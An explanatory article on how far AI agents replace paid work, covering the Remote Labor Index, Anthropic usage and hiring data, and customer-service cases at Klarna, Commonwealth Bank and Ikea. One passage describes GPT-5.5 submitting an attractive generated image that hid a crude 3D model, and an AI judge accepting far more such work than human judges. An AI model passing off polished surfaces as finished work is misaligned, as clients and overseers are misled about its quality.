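The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI can replace a paid worker on a whole project. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them and earned more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

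The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%). When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six (2.5%). The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives a rate of 16.1% for July 2026. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best rate may now be higher.

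The professionals earned about $580 per project on average. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per attempt. A client who tried it on every project could therefore pay up to about $950 for each acceptable result. Many attempts will have cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to identify the 38 acceptable results.

Judging an AI's work is harder than it seems. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For now, replacing a freelancer with AI still requires a person who can tell whether the work is good.

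Success on the index wouldn't amount to replacing a profession. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that projects like those in the index are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelance architect also has to find out what the client wants, without a finished brief to work from.

AI developers report more automation in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's results look more modest. Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The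 share that agents completed unaided would be even smaller if failed tasks were counted. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell these systems.

Outside the laboratories, finished work doesn't always increase as much as activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, and downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, so an employer who cut staff in proportion to the extra code would probably cut too many jobs.

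The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no input, as in "translate this document". It also counts feedback loops, such as when the user asks for an email and then for a more casual version. Patterns in which the user contributes more count as augmentation. Companies that build Claude into their software delegate more than people who use the chat website. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the website.

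These figures are weak evidence about jobs. If a clerk pastes in the letter about the glasses and writes "decide this", the index counts this as automation, even though she started the work and is responsible for the refund. The product also affects how much people delegate. The typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Anthropic, again analyzing its own product, found that in work associated with better-paid occupations, Claude produces more text per turn but users also take more turns, which the company interprets as a sign of augmentation.

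### Fewer hires rather than layoffs

In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two companies said AI had eliminated a role entirely and put someone out of work, but about two thirds hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten hired more because of AI, mostly for technical support and for introducing the systems. Nine cut contracted work, including work by outsourced support agents.

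If the refund shop ends its contract with a call centre, people there may lose their jobs, but the shop can truthfully say that it laid nobody off. It can also say this if it doesn't replace clerks who leave. The 58 companies aren't a representative sample, and managers may have been reluctant to discuss layoffs with researchers from the company that sells them the AI.

Anthropic's workforce shows how the four meanings can diverge. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They are responsible for this work but can't check all of it, so many now build tools to monitor it.

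Anthropic kept hiring, but junior employees' share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Because technical hiring grew overall, the number of junior hires fell less steeply than their share, but total technical hiring would have had to triple to keep that number steady. About a third of the machine-learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic is growing unusually fast, and a company with stable sales might respond to the same gains by cutting staff.

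Users of Claude worry about junior staff too. Over a third of the roughly 9,700 people surveyed for the index's June edition thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own. The survey measured expectations rather than actual job losses, and the respondents are frequent users, many of them programmers or managers.

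Companies that hire too few beginners eventually have too few experts. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that IBM found this when it reduced entry-level hiring, and that it is now recruiting more young people into redesigned jobs. The refund shop saves money by hiring no junior clerks, but it may have to spend those savings on replacing its two experienced reviewers when they retire.

### What happened in customer service

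Klarna, a Swedish payment company, is the best-known case of AI replacing customer-service staff. In 2024 it said its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer chats and did the work of 700 full-time employees. According to Fortune (2024), the company reported that the typical conversation took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, apparently because the chatbot made fewer errors than people.

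A chatbot can handle two-thirds of the chats while doing much less than two-thirds of the work. Suppose a company receives 2,000 easy chats that take a person five minutes each and 1,000 hard ones that take 20. If the chatbot handles all the easy ones, it takes over two-thirds of the chats but saves only a third of the working time. The comparison of two minutes with 11 may also mislead if people got the harder cases. Repeat inquiries are a better measure of quality, although some dissatisfied customers give up instead of asking again.

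In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, but Fortune (2025) reported that the recruits were freelancers for its outsourcing division and that the company was still not replacing other employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people logged in to work remotely, which Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup". He hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna was hiring through other companies.

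Newspapers widely reported this as the chatbot's failure. Siemiatkowski disagreed, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* relays his claim that AI was doing more of the customer service. By November 2025, he said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Both numbers come from the company.

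The arrangement was still in place in mid-2026. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's account of a Guardian report, the chatbot answers most of the basic questions, and a growing number of gig workers take the complex ones. Customers can reach people again, but the old jobs have not returned, and gig workers usually lack benefits such as paid leave and health insurance.

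Klarna also expects to keep shrinking. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski wants to reduce its workforce from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so it can reach its goal and still fill some of the vacancies.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to deal with them. In August the bank apologised, acknowledged that the jobs weren't redundant, and let the staff keep them. The bank said it had misjudged how much work remained for people, which can happen even when a bot handles its own share of calls well.

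At Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, a chatbot took over tasks without a matching loss of jobs. It can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, according to IBTimes UK. Instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, the company retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers. Its design business had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2024, though some of that would have come in anyway. A payment company may have no comparable business in which its former support staff could work.

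How often replacement lasts is uncertain. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna, along with Ford, among the companies that were rehiring. The outlet's other article cites a CNBC figure that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI had a costly reversal, which implies that the other half haven't had one so far. A reversal doesn't necessarily restore the old number of jobs, since Klarna counts as one although its chatbot still does most of the routine work.

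Customer service may also be at an early stage. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and customer service for no more than a few percent. Klarna built its chatbot with OpenAI, so Anthropic's data would not include it. Still, the data suggest that few companies have yet moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that can act, for example by paying for the broken glass.
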